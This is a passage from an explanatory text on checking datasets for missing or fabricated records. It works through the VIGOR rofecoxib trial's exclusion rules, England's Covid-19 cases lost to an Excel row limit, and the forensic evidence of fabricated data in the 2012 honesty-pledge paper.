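1. Obtain the dated protocol and analysis plan, with every amendment. Rules often change for good reasons. VIGOR was originally to stop after 95 confirmed stomach events. The FDA wanted more evidence on the most serious ones, so Merck amended the protocol to require at least 40 of those, which meant raising the total to 120. Li accepted the change because interim results had not prompted it. A checker who had only the final version could not have made that judgement.

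2. List all records in scope before looking at what the analysts excluded. The list should come from as far upstream as possible: clinic reports, hospital files, death certificates. Li went back to the adverse-event data and counted every patient with a cardiovascular event that the clinic's doctor considered serious. There were 111 on rofecoxib and 50 on naproxen. Merck's main analysis had 45 and 19, because it covered only events involving blood clots that an independent committee had confirmed.

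3. Apply the rule independently, working from its wording and not from the analysts' code. This tends to reveal ambiguities. "Events after 10 February" could mean heart attacks that happened after that date or reports that reached the company after it. A patient who had a heart attack on 8 February, and whose clinic reported it on the 15th, is in the data on the first reading and out on the second.

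4. Compare the two sets of exclusions record by record, because two lists of the same length can contain different patients. In VIGOR, 208 patients had possible stomach events, and Merck excluded 16 events that occurred more than 14 days after the patient stopped treatment. That should leave at least 192 patients, but the main analysis had 191. Li's review does not explain the difference. It is probably trivial, and a row ledger would have a line for it.

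5. Rerun the analysis with the excluded records restored. The table below does this for two of VIGOR's rules, and assumes for the stomach events that the committee would have confirmed all 16.

6. Look for rules that differ between outcomes or between arms. Write down the start date, end date and definition for each outcome side by side. Here the protocol and analysis plan would have been enough to expose the earlier date for heart attacks, without any patient data.

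| Rule | Excluded, rofecoxib | Excluded, naproxen | Ratio with the rule | Ratio without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach events more than 14 days after treatment | 6 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Heart attacks after 10 February 2000 | 3 | 0 | 4.25 | 5.00 |

The 14-day rule removed more events than the cut-off but made almost no difference. The cut-off removed three heart attacks, which changed the ratio noticeably because there were few overall. All three were in patients taking rofecoxib, but this alone is weak evidence of manipulation. If the drugs had been equally risky, three late heart attacks would all have fallen in the same arm one time in four, and the earlier results made rofecoxib the more likely arm.

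A rule worded identically for both arms can still affect them unequally. More patients stopped treatment early on rofecoxib than on naproxen (1,131 against 1,032, excluding those who stopped because of a stomach event), so a rule about events after treatment applied to more people on rofecoxib. The cardiovascular committee confirmed a larger share of cases on rofecoxib (46 of 65, or 71%) than on naproxen (20 of 33, or 61%), which gives no reason to suspect it of protecting the drug. Li's wider count gives no reason for suspicion either, since it put the risk on rofecoxib at 2.22 times that on naproxen, close to the 2.37 in Merck's analysis.

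Comparing dates would also have exposed a problem in the reporting on celecoxib, a rival drug of the same type. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a journal article that reported fewer ulcers on celecoxib after six months, although its authors already had results for the full twelve months, which showed no advantage. A reader with the protocol could have seen that the article left out half of the planned follow-up.

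### What regulated trials now keep

Companies that run drug trials have to keep far more evidence about their data than most academic authors do. Much of that evidence would not have helped with VIGOR, because nobody had lost or falsified the records of the three heart attacks.

US regulations on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11), already in force when VIGOR began, require a secure audit trail that logs the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and preserves the earlier entry. An audit trail would have recorded any deletion of a heart attack from the trial database or any change to its date. In VIGOR, the three events stayed in the database, and Merck reported them to the FDA. If Merck had kept its analysis plan in a system with an audit trail, the log might have shown when the cut-off first appeared. The regulations do not cover a journal manuscript in a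 word processor, and the editors could date the deletion from the manuscript only because a diskette had preserved it.

Source data verification tests authenticity. A monitor visits the clinic and compares entries in the trial database with the patient's medical file. This can reveal a heart attack that the clinic never reported or that it entered as chest pain. It would not have flagged the three late events, because the database recorded them correctly. Visiting 301 clinics is expensive, so sponsors now often check only a sample, or only the values that matter most to the result, and errors in the unchecked data can go unnoticed.

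Dataset traceability is the practice most relevant to the problem in VIGOR. For trials that started after December 2016, the FDA requires new drug applications to include data in two standard formats. The Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) holds the data as collected, with a row for each adverse event. The Analysis Data Model (ADaM) holds the tables that the statistical code reads, and its rows can include fields that identify the SDTM record they came from.

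Suppose a patient on rofecoxib had a heart attack on 20 February 2000. The SDTM table would have a row with that date. The ADaM table would list the same patient as "censored" on 10 February, meaning that the analysis stopped following them that day without an event, and another column could give the cut-off as the reason. A reviewer who searched for patients with a heart attack in the first table but not in the second would find three. However, the files would not show when Merck chose the cut-off date, and journal readers seldom receive these files.

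Under the CONSORT 2025 guideline, published reports of randomised trials should include a participant flow diagram. It shows how many people the investigators assessed, randomised, followed and analysed in each arm, with reasons for the losses. For VIGOR it would start with 9,539 people screened and 8,076 randomised. Every box would be the same with or without the three heart attacks, because the diagram counts patients, and these three remained in the analysis as people who had not had a heart attack by 10 February. A cryptographic proof that each participant was included would not reveal the missing heart attacks either.

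Another CONSORT 2025 checklist item, which covers the dates that define follow-up for both benefits and harms, would have helped more. An honest answer would have put both cut-off dates in the article, where reviewers could have asked why they differed. CONSORT has no inspectors, so the item helps only if authors answer accurately and editors read the answer.

ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice that regulators agreed in January 2025, has a section on data governance that covers trial data from capture to storage. Before analysis, the sponsor should finalise the datasets by a procedure set in advance, which may include reconciling the trial database with the separate database of safety reports. The sponsor should also document how it selected the data for analysis, in line with the statistical plan. Reconciling Merck's safety reports with the article's dataset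 would have identified the three heart attacks, and Merck would have had to document the cut-off as the reason for leaving them out. An inspector could then have asked when Merck chose the cut-off. The guideline does not require sponsors to publish these documents, so a journal editor would still have had to request them.

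## England's lost Covid-19 cases: finding records that vanished in transfer

Merck knew about the three heart attacks that the VIGOR article left out. In autumn 2020, by contrast, a government agency in England lost thousands of positive Covid-19 test results and took eight days to notice.

Public Health England (PHE), which then compiled the country's test results, found the fault on the night of Friday 2 October. According to its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), the daily figures from 25 September to 2 October had left out 15,841 cases. Three quarters of them (11,968) should have appeared in the last three days of that period. Everyone affected had received their test results as normal, but the fault kept their records from the contact tracers, who ask each infected person whom they have recently met and tell those contacts to isolate. PHE passed the missing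 records to the tracers by 1am on Saturday.

### How a spreadsheet lost the cases

Commercial laboratories sent PHE their results as CSV files, which are plain-text lists with no fixed limit on length. According to the BBC report *Excel* (Kelion, 2020), an automatic process at PHE then copied the results into Excel templates for upload to a central system. PHE's developers had chosen XLS, a format that dates from 1987, for the templates. XLS holds 65,536 rows, while the format that replaced it in 2007 holds 1,048,576 (iTnews, *File format fail behind England's COVID case underreporting*).

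Each test result took up several rows, so a template had room for only about 1,400 cases. (Dividing 65,536 rows by 1,400 cases gives about 47 rows per case, which is more than "several" suggests.) If a laboratory's file contained 1,900 cases, the template would keep the first 1,400 and omit the last 500.

A cap like this removes nothing until the number of records exceeds the limit, then removes everything above it. PHE lost about 775 cases a day over the first five days and about 4,000 a day over the last three. On 2 October the UK dashboard showed 6,968 new cases and should have shown another 4,786, according to Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*. About 41% of that day's cases were missing.

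Opposition MPs asked why nobody had noticed until Friday night (House of Commons, *Covid-19 Update*, 2020). In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, blamed a failure in the automated transfer of files but did not say why it had triggered no warning. The likely reason is that a shortened spreadsheet is still valid. The central system could open it, read every row and finish normally, because nothing in the file gave the number of cases the laboratory had sent. The program that filled the template could have stopped when it ran out of room, but its developers would have had to program it to do so.

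Baroness Harding, who ran the contact-tracing service, gave a different account in a letter to a committee chair that UK Parliament published. She denied that the old format was the cause and wrote that some Excel files had exceeded a size threshold "and so were not uploaded". On her account, the central system received nothing from those files, whereas on Kelion's it received the first 1,400 cases from each. UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* reported PHE's explanation that some files exceeded the maximum size, which fits either account. The difference matters because a check that finds shortened files can miss a file that never arrived.

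### What the delay cost

*Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) gave the first estimate of the harm by comparing 315 English districts before and after the fault. Some districts had many more late cases than others, apparently by chance, so a sharper rise in infections there could be attributed to delayed tracing. The paper estimated 126,836 to 185,188 additional infections and 1,521 to 2,049 additional deaths. These ranges reflect different choices of model and are not confidence intervals. Fetzer and Graeber advised against taking these figures at face value, because infections spread between districts and do not grow linearly.

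The journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), reports the result differently. Properly traced cases led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over the following six weeks than cases that tracers initially missed.

*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) compared 15,285 people whose cases were delayed with 43,742 other cases from the same days. Tracers finished with the delayed cases three days later on average. Any harm should appear mainly among the contacts of the cases' contacts, whose infection rate was almost the same in both groups (5.8% and 5.7%). Among those outside the household, the rate was higher in the delayed group (7.9% against 5.9%). Hospital admissions hardly differed, and deaths were too rare to compare.

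The second study is also limited, because it covers only contacts whom people named to the tracers. The backlog may also have slowed tracing for everyone else, including the comparison group, which would hide some of the harm. Several of the study's authors worked for the UK Health Security Agency, PHE's successor. Even so, the first estimate is hard to believe. It implies about 25 extra infections for each late case. Johns Hopkins' *Does contact tracing work* (2021), a review of the working paper, suggests this would require implausibly high infection rates and implausibly successful tracing. Findlater and colleagues' delayed cases named only about three contacts each, and about 7% of those contacts later tested positive. The true harm was probably well below Fetzer and Graeber's figures, though nobody has measured it precisely.

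### Comparing counts with the sender

The laboratories had filed their results without trouble, so each could have counted its positive tests and sent PHE the total. PHE could then have compared this control total with the number of cases that reached the central system. If a laboratory had sent 1,900 cases and only 1,400 had arrived, the mismatch would have exposed the fault on the first day. The check would have taken only a few lines of code.

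The count has to come from before the step that might lose records. If PHE had counted the rows in its template and then the rows in the central system, it would have got 65,536 both times. The comparison should also use cases rather than rows, because a conversion that turns 47 rows per case into one changes the number of rows even when no cases are lost.

Counting files is easier still, but which checks work depends on whose account of the fault is right:

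| Check | Files cut at the row limit | Whole files rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Compare files sent with files loaded | misses the loss | finds it |
| Look for loaded files with exactly 65,536 rows | finds it | misses the loss |
| Compare cases sent with cases loaded | finds it | finds it |

PHE's immediate fix was to split large files so that none reached the limit. This removed one cause of lost records. A control total would also detect losses from causes nobody has thought of, such as a laboratory's upload failing halfway.

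Equal totals don't prove that the records are the same. A transfer that loses 50 cases and loads another 50 twice leaves the count unchanged. Also comparing the sum of a numerical field, such as patients' ages, makes such an error much less likely to go unnoticed. Separate totals for each laboratory and day help locate a shortfall.

Outsiders can sometimes make a control total from old versions of public data. PHE did not publish where the missing cases were, so Fetzer and Graeber worked it out from the dashboard. For each district they took the tests from each day between 20 and 27 September, and subtracted the number of cases known on 2 October from the number known in November:

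late cases in a district = Σ (cases known in November − cases known on 2 October)

The estimate for all of England was 7,242 missing cases, less than half the official total, because it excluded the most recent tests, for which ordinary reporting delays would have distorted the count. The method needs a later, complete version of the data, so it could measure the loss only after PHE had corrected the records.

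### A row ledger

Suppose a hospital exports 10,000 patient records and the published analysis uses 9,412. The control total shows that 588 are gone. A row ledger shows where they went:

| Step | Records in | Removed | Records out | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the export | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | – |
| Remove duplicates | 10,000 | 240 | 9,760 | Same patient and admission entered twice |
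| Apply the age rule | 9,760 | 260 | 9,500 | Patient under 18 |
| Add clinic details | 9,500 | 61 | 9,439 | None |
| Fit the regression | 9,439 | 27 | 9,412 | None |

Each line should balance, and each step should start with the number of patients left after the previous step. This ledger balances, but only 500 of the 588 removals have a recorded reason. The other 88 patients disappeared at two steps where the analyst had not meant to remove anyone.

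The first of these steps merged the patients with a file of clinics, using an inner join, which keeps a record only if its key appears in both files. Sixty-one patients had a clinic code that was missing from the clinic file, and the join dropped them without a message. A left join would have kept all 9,500 patients, with blank clinic details for those 61. Inner joins are the default in SQL, the standard database language, and in pandas, the most common data library for Python. Stata, a statistics program popular with economists, keeps unmatched records by default and prints how many there were.

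The regression then dropped 27 patients who were missing a value for one of its variables. R's standard regression function does this by default, and the only notice is a line in the printed summary. Adding a variable to a model can therefore change which patients are included, so two columns of the same results table may be based on different sets of patients.

An analyst who finds such a loss should either restore the missing patients or write an exclusion rule that readers can judge. Until then the data are incomplete, even though the 88 missing patients make up less than 1% of the records.

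How much the 88 missing patients matter depends on the result. Suppose 941 of the other 9,412 died, or 10.0%. The death rate among all 9,500 eligible patients would be 9.9% if all 88 survived and 10.8% if all 88 died, so a claim that about a tenth of patients died holds either way. A comparison between two small clinics might not hold if most of the 88 came from one of them. Similarly, four missing years for New Zealand moved the debt study's average by more than a percentage point.

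The code should write the counts into the ledger, since an analyst who types them by hand can make any ledger balance. This also applies when an AI agent writes the code, because that code is subject to the same silent defaults.

Findlater and colleagues also report the number of records at each step for the lost Covid-19 cases. They started with 15,861 affected records, matched 15,467 to the contact-tracing database, and had 15,285 left after cleaning. Their starting figure is 20 higher than PHE announced, and they do not explain the difference.

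### Listing the missing records

To find which records a step removed, a checker needs a key, an identifier that belongs to only one record, such as a patient number or the barcode on a test. The checker first lists the keys in the source that are not in the dataset, which identify the missing records. The checker then lists the keys in the dataset that are not in the source, which could belong to entries made to test the system, patients from another study or fabricated records.

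Running the comparison in both directions also catches faults in the keys. For example, Excel tends to strip leading zeros, so patient 00412 becomes patient 412. The first list would then show 00412 as missing, and the second would show 412 as unexplained. Someone who ran only the first comparison would search for a missing patient whose record was still in the data under the altered key.

Real keys are often worse than this. Findlater and colleagues matched records in repeated rounds, using combinations of laboratory identifier, NHS number, name, date of birth and postcode, and still found no match for 394 records. An unmatched record may be lost, or someone may have misspelled a surname, and the only way to tell is to check the individual records.

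After listing the missing records, the checker can compare them with the ones that stayed. All of England's missing cases came from community testing, so hospital cases made up too large a share of the published figures. The late cases were also unevenly spread across the country. Adur had 6.3 per 100,000 people and Watford had 3.4, although the epidemic had been developing similarly in both districts. This unevenness was less of a problem because Fetzer and Graeber found no link between the number of late cases and a long list of local characteristics.

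The missing cases differed from the others most in their dates, which were concentrated at the end of the period. An analysis of which areas had the most infections might still have been roughly right, but an estimate of how fast infections were growing would have been badly wrong. A comparison of removed and retained records should therefore include the variable that the analysis is about, as well as the usual age, sex and region.

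When there is no source list to compare with, a simpler check is to look for gaps in serial numbers. If a clinic numbers its patients in sequence and the file jumps from 118 to 122, the three missing numbers need an explanation. It may be harmless, for instance if the clinic cancelled those registrations. Gaps would be normal in a file of only positive tests, because negative tests are numbered in the same sequence.

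Records cut from the end of a file leave no gap inside it. If a laboratory numbers its positive cases and the spreadsheet stops at 1,400, no number from 1 to 1,400 is missing. The gap appears only between files, when the next one starts at 1,901 instead of 1,401.

### Round limits and sudden plateaus

A reader can see signs of some losses without access to the source, because software limits tend to be powers of two or round decimal numbers. The two Excel formats stop at 2¹⁶ and 2²⁰ rows, and many web services return at most 1,000 or 10,000 records per request. A file whose row count exactly matches one of these limits may be complete, but the analyst should check the count with the source.

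Files are best checked in their earliest form, because later processing can hide signs of missing records. In England the suspicious number was 65,536 rows, but reducing these to one row per case gave about 1,400 cases, a number that would not raise suspicion.

A cap can also show up in a chart as a plateau. The Eclectic Light Company's *How do you lose 16,000 cases of Covid-19?* (2020) describes how the UK's daily count passed 6,500 for the first time on 24 September, changed little over the following week and was hovering around 7,000 on 2 October. This was odd in a growing epidemic, but the Office for National Statistics had just said, according to Hancock, that the rate of increase might be falling. Readers couldn't tell from the chart whether the epidemic was slowing or the spreadsheet was full.

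The corrected data make the fault much easier to see. Normally 94% to 96% of positive tests appeared in the published figures within five days, but Fetzer and Graeber found that this share fell to roughly 60%. The average for the week to 1 October was 8,688 cases a day by test date but 6,260 by reporting date, according to the John O'Groat Journal's *What the daily figures on new Covid-19 cases do and don't tell us*. Part of that gap had opened earlier in September because reporting was getting slower. Nobody could have seen the full gap at the time because the lost cases were missing from both series.

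The same kind of break can appear in the distribution of a single variable. If the number of hospital stays falls gradually with length up to 30 days and then drops to zero, someone may have removed the longer stays, or the study may have stopped following patients at 30 days. A sharp cutoff, like a plateau, is a reason to ask for a control total, but it does not prove that records are missing.

### Sampling from the source

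Comparing every key is easy when both lists are electronic. If the source records are on paper, or a hospital will not release its full list, checking a random sample can still reveal missing records.

Suppose a share q of the source records is missing from the data. A record drawn at random from the source is present with probability 1 − q. If a checker draws k records, the chance that all of them are present is (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance of hitting at least one missing record is

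1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 2% and k = 150, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The formula treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the source is much larger than the sample. The number of draws needed for a 95% chance rises quickly as the missing share falls:

| Share of records missing | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.88% (the 88 patients above) | 339 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

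If tracing one record takes five minutes, 149 draws take about twelve hours and 2,995 take about 250. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a few deleted patients, but it works well for large losses such as England's. Fetzer and Graeber estimate that 15% to 20% of that week's new cases were missing. At 15%, a clerk who picked 19 positive tests at random from the laboratories' files and looked for each in the central system would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The clerk would have needed to pick from the whole of each file, though, because the first 19 rows would all have been in the central system.

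The sample must come from the source, because a sample drawn from the package cannot include a record that the package is missing, however large k is. Auditors look for unbooked sales in the shipping documents rather than the ledger for the same reason.

A sample of 150 records with none missing means only that a loss of 2% or more would probably have been found. The checker should also look in the list of exclusions before calling a sampled record missing.

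### Software that keeps count

The opposition asked Hancock to publish diagrams of the government's data systems so that others could look for similar faults. According to Kelion, he replied that a file-size error "wouldn't necessarily appear on those sorts of flowcharts". That is true of a chart that shows only which system sends data to which, but one that also gives the number of records at each arrow could have shown the loss.

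Robert Challen's dtrackr, an add-on for the statistical language R, draws charts of this second kind. The analyst tells it to start tracking a dataset, then filters, merges and groups the data with nearly the same commands as usual. At each step, dtrackr stores the number of records alongside the data. For an exclusion, the analyst writes the condition and the reason, such as patients under 18 being ineligible, and the software counts the records removed. It can also keep the excluded records so that a reader can compare them with the others. For a join, it records the number of rows in each file and in the result. At the end, it prints a flowchart much like the participant diagram in a drug trial.

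The analyst doesn't have to keep a ledger by hand, and the counts come from the data. But dtrackr only logs steps that use its own versions of the commands. If the analyst removes rows some other way, the chart won't show that step, though the next recorded count will be lower than the last and a careful reader may notice.

Counts alone do not show whether a step changed the make-up of the data. Stefan Grafberger and colleagues built mlinspect, a Python library, to detect such changes. They designed it for machine-learning code, but the idea is general. The user names the columns to watch, such as age group or sex, and mlinspect identifies the sequence of operations in the code and measures each group's share of the data before and after each operation. If people over 65 make up 30% of the patients before a join and 20% after it, their share has fallen by a third, and mlinspect flags the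 join if that fall exceeds the user's threshold. It can do this even after the code has deleted the age column, because it keeps that information separately.

A flag may have a harmless explanation. For example, a study of pregnancy should exclude older patients. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because a filter can remove patients who did badly without changing the balance of ages. This raises no flag unless the user also chose to monitor the outcome.

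Both tools start with the first file the code reads. If an analyst had used dtrackr on the central system's data in September 2020, the flowchart would have begun with the cases that fitted in the spreadsheets, and its counts would have balanced at every step.

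## The 2012 honesty-pledge paper: posted data compared with source records

A row ledger counts every row in the first file, including any that somebody invented or altered. A checker can find those rows only by examining the file for odd patterns or comparing it with an earlier copy. Investigators did both with the data from a well-known paper on honesty.

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top than at the bottom. They ran two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurer. In 2020 the five authors and two colleagues published six studies that failed to replicate the laboratory results, and posted the 2012 data along with the new data.

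PNAS retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, after critics showed that the insurance data were not genuine. In 2023 a separate dispute began over the first laboratory experiment.

### A flat distribution and two fonts

The insurer asked customers to write down the current odometer readings of up to four cars. Some customers, chosen at random, signed a promise of truthfulness at the top of the form, and the rest signed at the bottom. The researchers subtracted the reading already on file from the new one to get the miles driven. Customers who signed at the top reported 2,400 more miles (10.3%). The researchers interpreted this as a sign of honesty, since drivers have a reason to understate their mileage.

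The 2020 paper reported that the two groups' earlier readings differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone had signed anything, and suggested that randomisation may have failed. A team of anonymous researchers later downloaded the file and found signs of fabrication, which they published in 2021 with Data Colada, a blog run by the business-school professors Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson.

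Most people drive a moderate distance, so a chart of real mileages has a hump. In the posted file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. If 13,488 policies were spread evenly over that range, each band of 5,000 miles would hold about 1,349. For the first car on each policy, the band from 40,000 to 45,000 miles held 1,313, the band from 45,000 to 50,000 held 1,339, and no distance exceeded 50,000. A random number generator set to pick between 0 and 50,000 produces this pattern and an average of 25,000, roughly what the paper reported.

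Data Colada thought it unlikely that the insurer had dropped customers with very high mileage, because the time between readings varied. A 50,000-mile cutoff would have dropped someone who drove just over 50,000 miles in three years but kept someone who drove 49,998 in one. It also would not explain why the distribution was flat below the cutoff.

People who write down a mileage often round it, and the earlier readings contain many multiples of 100 and 1,000. The later readings contain no more of these than chance would produce, although thousands of customers had supposedly written them by hand.

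Half of the earlier odometer readings for the first car were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria, 6,744 each. Calibri rows tended to have a closely matching row in Cambria, with readings that were higher by less than 1,000 miles. All 22 Calibri policies with four cars had a Cambria match that was this close for every car. Round numbers were common among the Calibri readings but not the Cambria ones, as one would expect if somebody had copied the Calibri rows and added a random number between 0 and 1,000 to each reading. Data Colada ran a million simulations designed to make the two halves as similar as chance plausibly could, and none produced halves as similar as those in the posted data.

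The fonts survived only because the authors posted an Excel file. Archives often prefer CSV files because many programs can open them, but saving a spreadsheet as CSV discards its fonts and formulas, so the original file is worth keeping next to the converted one.

### The insurer's count

Readers could not tell from the file alone how many of the policies were real. The insurer, The Hartford, later retrieved the data it had sent to Ariely and told NPR that they looked dramatically different from the published data. Fountain (2023) reported that the company had supplied about 3,700 policies, while the paper used more than 13,000.

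On that count, about 9,800 of the 13,488 published rows, or nearly three quarters, cannot be original records. The fonts had suggested that 6,744 rows were copies and the other 6,744 were originals. If The Hartford found the right file, about 3,000 of those supposed originals were not original either, which the fonts had not revealed. The file's record count served as a control total and exposed the surplus, just as a count from the laboratories would have exposed the missing records in England.

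The count doesn't show which rows are genuine or whether their values are intact. Finding out would require matching the two files policy by policy, which outsiders can't easily do because the posted file masks the policy numbers.

It also does not show who added the rows. In 2021 Data Colada listed three possibilities: Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the insurer. Ariely had told the bloggers that he was the only author in touch with the company. The file's properties named him as its creator, and in February 2011 he emailed Mazar a version that already had both fonts and all the rows. Excel would also name him as the creator if he had pasted the company's data into a new spreadsheet, which weakens this evidence.

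The Hartford says the data was changed after it gave the file to Ariely and before publication, according to NPR's *Did two honesty researchers fabricate their data?*. It called the published data "manipulated inappropriately and supplemented by synthesized or fabricated data". This statement is important evidence, but the company is not disinterested, because one of its employees was among the three possible sources of the changes. If the company had issued a hash of the file when it sent the data, others could now verify what it sent without relying on its word.

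Ariely denies falsifying anything. In a statement quoted by Big Think, he said that the company had collected, entered, merged and anonymised the data before sending them to him. In 2023 he told NPR, "Getting the data file was the extent of my involvement with the data." According to Data Colada, he told Mazar in 2011 that he had relabelled the two conditions while preparing the file for her and had switched them by mistake. Relabelling the conditions is more involvement than his 2023 statement suggests, but it is very different from inventing thousands of policies.

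### Rows out of order

In the first laboratory experiment, at the University of North Carolina in 2010, 101 participants solved maths puzzles for $1 each, reported their own scores, and then claimed travel expenses on a mock tax form. The experimenters could secretly check the scores. Of those who signed the form at the bottom, 79% overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Those who signed at the bottom claimed an average of $9.62 in expenses, compared with $5.27 for those who signed at the top.

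The three bloggers examined this dataset in a second investigation. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) write that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data.

The rows of the posted spreadsheet are sorted by condition and then by participant number, with a few exceptions. Participant 49 appears twice, with identical demographic details. Six more rows are out of sequence where the group that signed at the top meets the group that signed at the bottom. The bloggers knew of no way to sort the data into this order, so they inferred that someone had moved rows or changed participant numbers by hand.

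These eight rows also show a very large effect on expense claims. Comparing the two groups on these rows alone gives a t-statistic of 21.92, when about 2.4 would be significant at the 5% level. But a determined critic can find something odd in most spreadsheets, and a few odd rows might support the hypothesis by chance, so the bloggers needed evidence that did not depend on the results.

They found it in calcChain, one of the hidden smaller files that make up an Excel file. It lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. A formula keeps its place in the list even if somebody later moves its row. Suppose a spreadsheet has formulas in rows 2 to 11 and somebody moves row 7 to row 12. The list still puts that formula between those in rows 6 and 8, which shows where it came from.

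In the posted file, row 70 holds participant 7, in the group that signed at the bottom. In calcChain, row 70 comes between rows 3 and 4, which hold participants 3 and 10 from the control group, whose members did not sign. Participant 7 would fit there in numerical order. The bloggers concluded that somebody had moved this participant from the control group to the group that signed at the bottom. Participants 51 and 52 also seemed to have come from the control group, where they would have been between participants 50 and 53. Participant 12 seemed to have moved from the group that signed at the bottom to the one that signed at the top.

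Not every row fitted this pattern. Participant 91's row had apparently moved only within the same group, which would have changed nothing, and Uri and colleagues say they cannot explain everything odd in calcChain.

CalcChain contains no names or dates. It would look the same if an honest assistant had found six people in the wrong group and moved them to the right one. Ruling out that explanation requires the data from before the move.

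### Comparing the files with earlier versions

In autumn 2021 the bloggers sent Harvard Business School, where Gino was then a professor, a report of about 18 pages on four of her studies. Harvard's investigators had access to survey accounts and earlier files that outsiders could not see, and they produced a report of 1,288 pages.

A forensic firm hired by Harvard compared the data behind each published result with an earlier version. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) describe the findings in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*, using the retraction requests that Gino had attached to her lawsuit against Harvard and the three of them. As defendants, they had a stake in how readers saw the findings. They report that in all four studies, the later version supported the hypothesis more strongly than the earlier one.

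| Study | Suspicious signs in the later file | Earlier data | Differences the firm reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a form (2012) | 9 rows duplicated or out of order | Research assistant's file | 11 of 101 rows had no match; 52% of responses had entries modified without apparent cause |
| Cheating and creativity (2014) | 13 rows out of order | Earlier spreadsheet | Some coin-toss reports changed from 0 to 1; the effect on a word test was not significant in the earlier data |
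| Arguing against one's own view (2015) | 20 students gave "Harvard" as their class year | Two files from Qualtrics, an online survey platform | 25 rows matched neither file; the main effect was not significant in the original data |
| Networking and feeling impure (2020) | Ratings contradicted participants' own words | One Qualtrics file | 168 rows altered |

For the 2012 study, the firm matched rows on participant number and condition. All eight participant numbers that the bloggers had flagged were among the 11 unmatched rows. If the bloggers had picked eight of the 101 rows at random, the chance that all eight would be unmatched would have been C(11,8)/C(101,8), or about one in 1.2 billion.

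The comparison also corrected and extended what the bloggers had inferred from the posted file. Participant 91, whose move had looked harmless, was among the unmatched rows, and the firm found many changed values that could not be detected from the row order. Participant 13 appears twice in the posted file with different demographic details, which the bloggers had taken for a typing error. The same duplicate was already in the research assistant's file, which supports their explanation.

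A checker who finds altered rows has to restore the original values, because deleting the rows can bias the result. The firm's recalculation for the 2012 study used only the matched rows, and Uri and colleagues warn that this still exaggerates the effect. They compare it to rolling a die, changing every six to a one, and then deleting the changed rolls. The remaining rolls are all between one and five, so they average 3.0 instead of 3.5.

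The quality of the earlier data varied. For the 2015 and 2020 studies, the investigators used files from the platform where participants had typed their answers, which is close to the source record. For the 2012 study, participants had filled in paper forms, so the assistant's spreadsheet was already a transcription. For the 2014 study, the firm had two spreadsheets, both with file properties listing Gino as the person who created and last saved them.

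Differences between two spreadsheets by the same person show that the data changed, but not which version is correct. The earlier 2014 file had cells highlighted in grey, and those cells had different values in the later file. The highlighting could mark results to falsify or entries that an honest analyst thought needed correcting. Only the participants' original answers could settle which.

### Which version is genuine?

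The 2020 study offers the best evidence on this question. Each of its 599 participants wrote about their hopes, their duties or what they had done the day before. They then read about a networking event, rated on seven scales how impure it made them feel, and described their feelings in a few words. The paper predicted that participants who wrote about duties would give the highest ratings and those who wrote about hopes would give the lowest.

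Because each participant had written a different essay, investigators could match each posted row to the original Qualtrics row. *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) uses that report to reconstruct the original ratings. Impurity ratings differed in 104 rows. In the duties group, 88 participants had higher ratings in the posted file, including 58 whose ratings had changed from all 1s to all 2s. In the hopes group, 16 participants had lower ratings. The other 64 altered rows differed only in questions about whether the participant intended to network. The predicted effect appeared only in the posted file.

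Gino suggested to Harvard that a research assistant might have made honest errors while cleaning the data, or that the posted file might be genuine and somebody with access to her Qualtrics account might have altered the data there. In her legal complaint, she maintains that Harvard never proved otherwise.

Simmons finds honest errors hard to believe, because there were so many changes and they strongly favoured the hypothesis. He tested the other explanation against the words participants wrote. Participant 538 wrote that the event felt "dirty". This person's ratings on every scale are 7, the highest, in the Qualtrics file and 1 in the posted file. Across the altered rows, people with higher impurity ratings in the Qualtrics file used more negative words, as one would expect, while people with higher ratings in the posted file used more positive words.

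If the posted file were genuine, participants would have given ratings that contradicted their own written answers, and an intruder would have changed the ratings in the source records to match those answers. I find this hard to believe, although Simmons was a defendant in Gino's lawsuit when he wrote the post. His test works because whoever changed the ratings left the written answers alone. If the survey had collected only numerical answers, investigators would have needed other evidence, such as the platform's log of edits.

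### The research assistant's file

Gino's side disputes that the assistant's file was the right comparison for the 2012 experiment. An article in Poets&Quants (2025), a news site about business schools, argues that payment receipts show the file was not the final, cleaned version of the paper records. If so, a difference between the two files would not show that Gino changed anything.

Receipts are good evidence because people create them for another purpose. The assistant's file has 98 rows and the published data have 101, so receipts for 101 participants would show that three people were missing from the assistant's file. Receipts alone would not explain why other participants changed groups, but if they recorded how much each person received, a checker could compare those amounts with the scores and expenses in both files.

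*Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) sets out a timeline from a court filing by Harvard. The assistant emailed her file to Gino on Friday 16 July 2010, and Gino saved it on Saturday evening. Less than 22 hours later, Gino sent her co-authors results based on the version with 101 rows. Nine days later, the assistant sent the experiment's data again, still without the anomalies. Simonsohn concludes that only Gino had time to make the changes. Harvard's forensic expert, Julian Ackert, considers it implausible that the assistant would have kept using the old data if she had helped to revise them.

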